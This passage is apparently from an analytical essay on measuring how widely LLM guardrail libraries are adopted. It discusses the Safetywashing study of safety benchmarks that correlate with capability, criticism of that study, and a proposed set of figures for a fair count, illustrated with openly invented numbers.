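The evidence here doesn't show whether users who start with format checks later add harm checks. The catalogue makes `valid-json` and the Llama Guard wrapper equally easy to find, and Guardrails AI's own descriptions moved from structure towards risk, but neither fact shows what customers did. The download figures, code studies and surveys don't follow the same teams over time. An analyst could use the change histories of public projects to find those that began with format checks and record when, if ever, each one added a harm check.

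A comparison group is essential because growing applications tend to add safeguards anyway. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 15% of projects that started with a guardrail library's format checks add a harm check within a year, compared with 10% of similar projects that use only Pydantic. The library then accounts for at most 5 of the 15 percentage points. Of the 600 applications without a harm check, 90 would add one, at most 30 of them because of the library. If half of those 30 checks come from safety research and half of those block, the library adds at most seven or eight applications to the original 100.

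There is also no need to count these applications toward the harm-check total in advance. Each one will be counted if its developer turns the check on, which may never happen.

### Calling general progress safety progress

Counting all uses of guardrail libraries together would make progress in building useful applications look like progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with safety benchmarks. The term means presenting a technique as safety research when it doesn't improve safety more than it improves other properties.

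To find benchmarks open to this, they collected several dozen language models' scores on tests of general ability, such as maths and reasoning. They combined each model's scores into a single capabilities score, giving more weight to the tests that best separated the models. Then they checked how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and one below zero would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

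| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Its answers suit human preferences | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists them | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Around half of the benchmarks had high correlations. A company could raise its score on those just by training a bigger model, then present the gain as progress in safety.

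Ren and colleagues didn't study guardrail libraries, but their reasoning suggests testing any adoption figure by asking whether it would rise if developers got better at building working applications and did nothing more about harm. A download total would rise. If the 600 applications without a harm check grew to 1,600 while the other 400 did not change, reported adoption would double from 1,000 to 2,000, but safety research would still be blocking harm in the same 100 applications.

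Ren and colleagues also describe how the mislabelling happens, and two of their explanations fit guardrails well. The first is "safety by association", in which work counts as safety research because of who did it or what surrounds it. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* discusses Outlines under the heading "Prompt- or Decoding-Time Alignment", alongside methods for steering a model away from toxic text. The paper states clearly that grammar constraints mainly affect surface properties such as syntax, but anyone counting alignment techniques by heading would include a JSON tool. The second explanation is public relations. Sinch, for instance, had an obvious interest in describing retry logic as "safety infrastructure". Neither case requires dishonesty, and Ren and colleagues accept that people can exploit a vague term without meaning to.

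The paper's method has drawn reasonable criticism. On *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum page summarising the work, one commenter objected that the correlations describe the history of AI more than the benchmarks. Newer models are more capable and have also had more safety work, so the two could rise together without one causing the other. The commenter added that choosing models with extra safety training could lower a correlation. A co-author agreed that a correlation doesn't prove an intrinsic or causal link, but defended using correlations as a practical starting point for finding the problems that bigger models won't solve.

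Small samples are another weakness. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for agents, found that one measure's correlation with a test of general knowledge fell from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across 20. An apparent trade-off between two safety measures disappeared when the audit expanded from 7 models to 18. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models for their main results, so their figures should be more stable than a nine-model estimate, but they could still change with a different selection of models.

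These objections weaken the evidence about particular benchmarks more than they weaken the warning. They also matter less for guardrails, because an analyst with access to an application can see what its checks are for by reading its configuration, rather than inferring it from a correlation.

### The figures in a fair count

A fair count would need only a few numbers. All the values here are made up, and all but those in the last row come from the example.

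| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Live applications that run a named guardrail library | 1,000 |
| Those with at least one harm check switched on | 400 |
| Those whose harm check comes from safety research, under a published rule | 200 |
| Those in which that check blocks instead of logging | 100 |
| Outputs blocked per 100,000, and how many of those blocks a human reviewer agreed with | 30 and 20 |

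The count should separately list applications that use only format or quality checks, so that readers who consider reliability part of safety can add them back. It should also break down the results by library.

The last row takes the most work because someone has to get access to companies' logs and read them. They would also have to read a sample of the outputs that passed, since a filter doesn't record the insults it fails to recognise.
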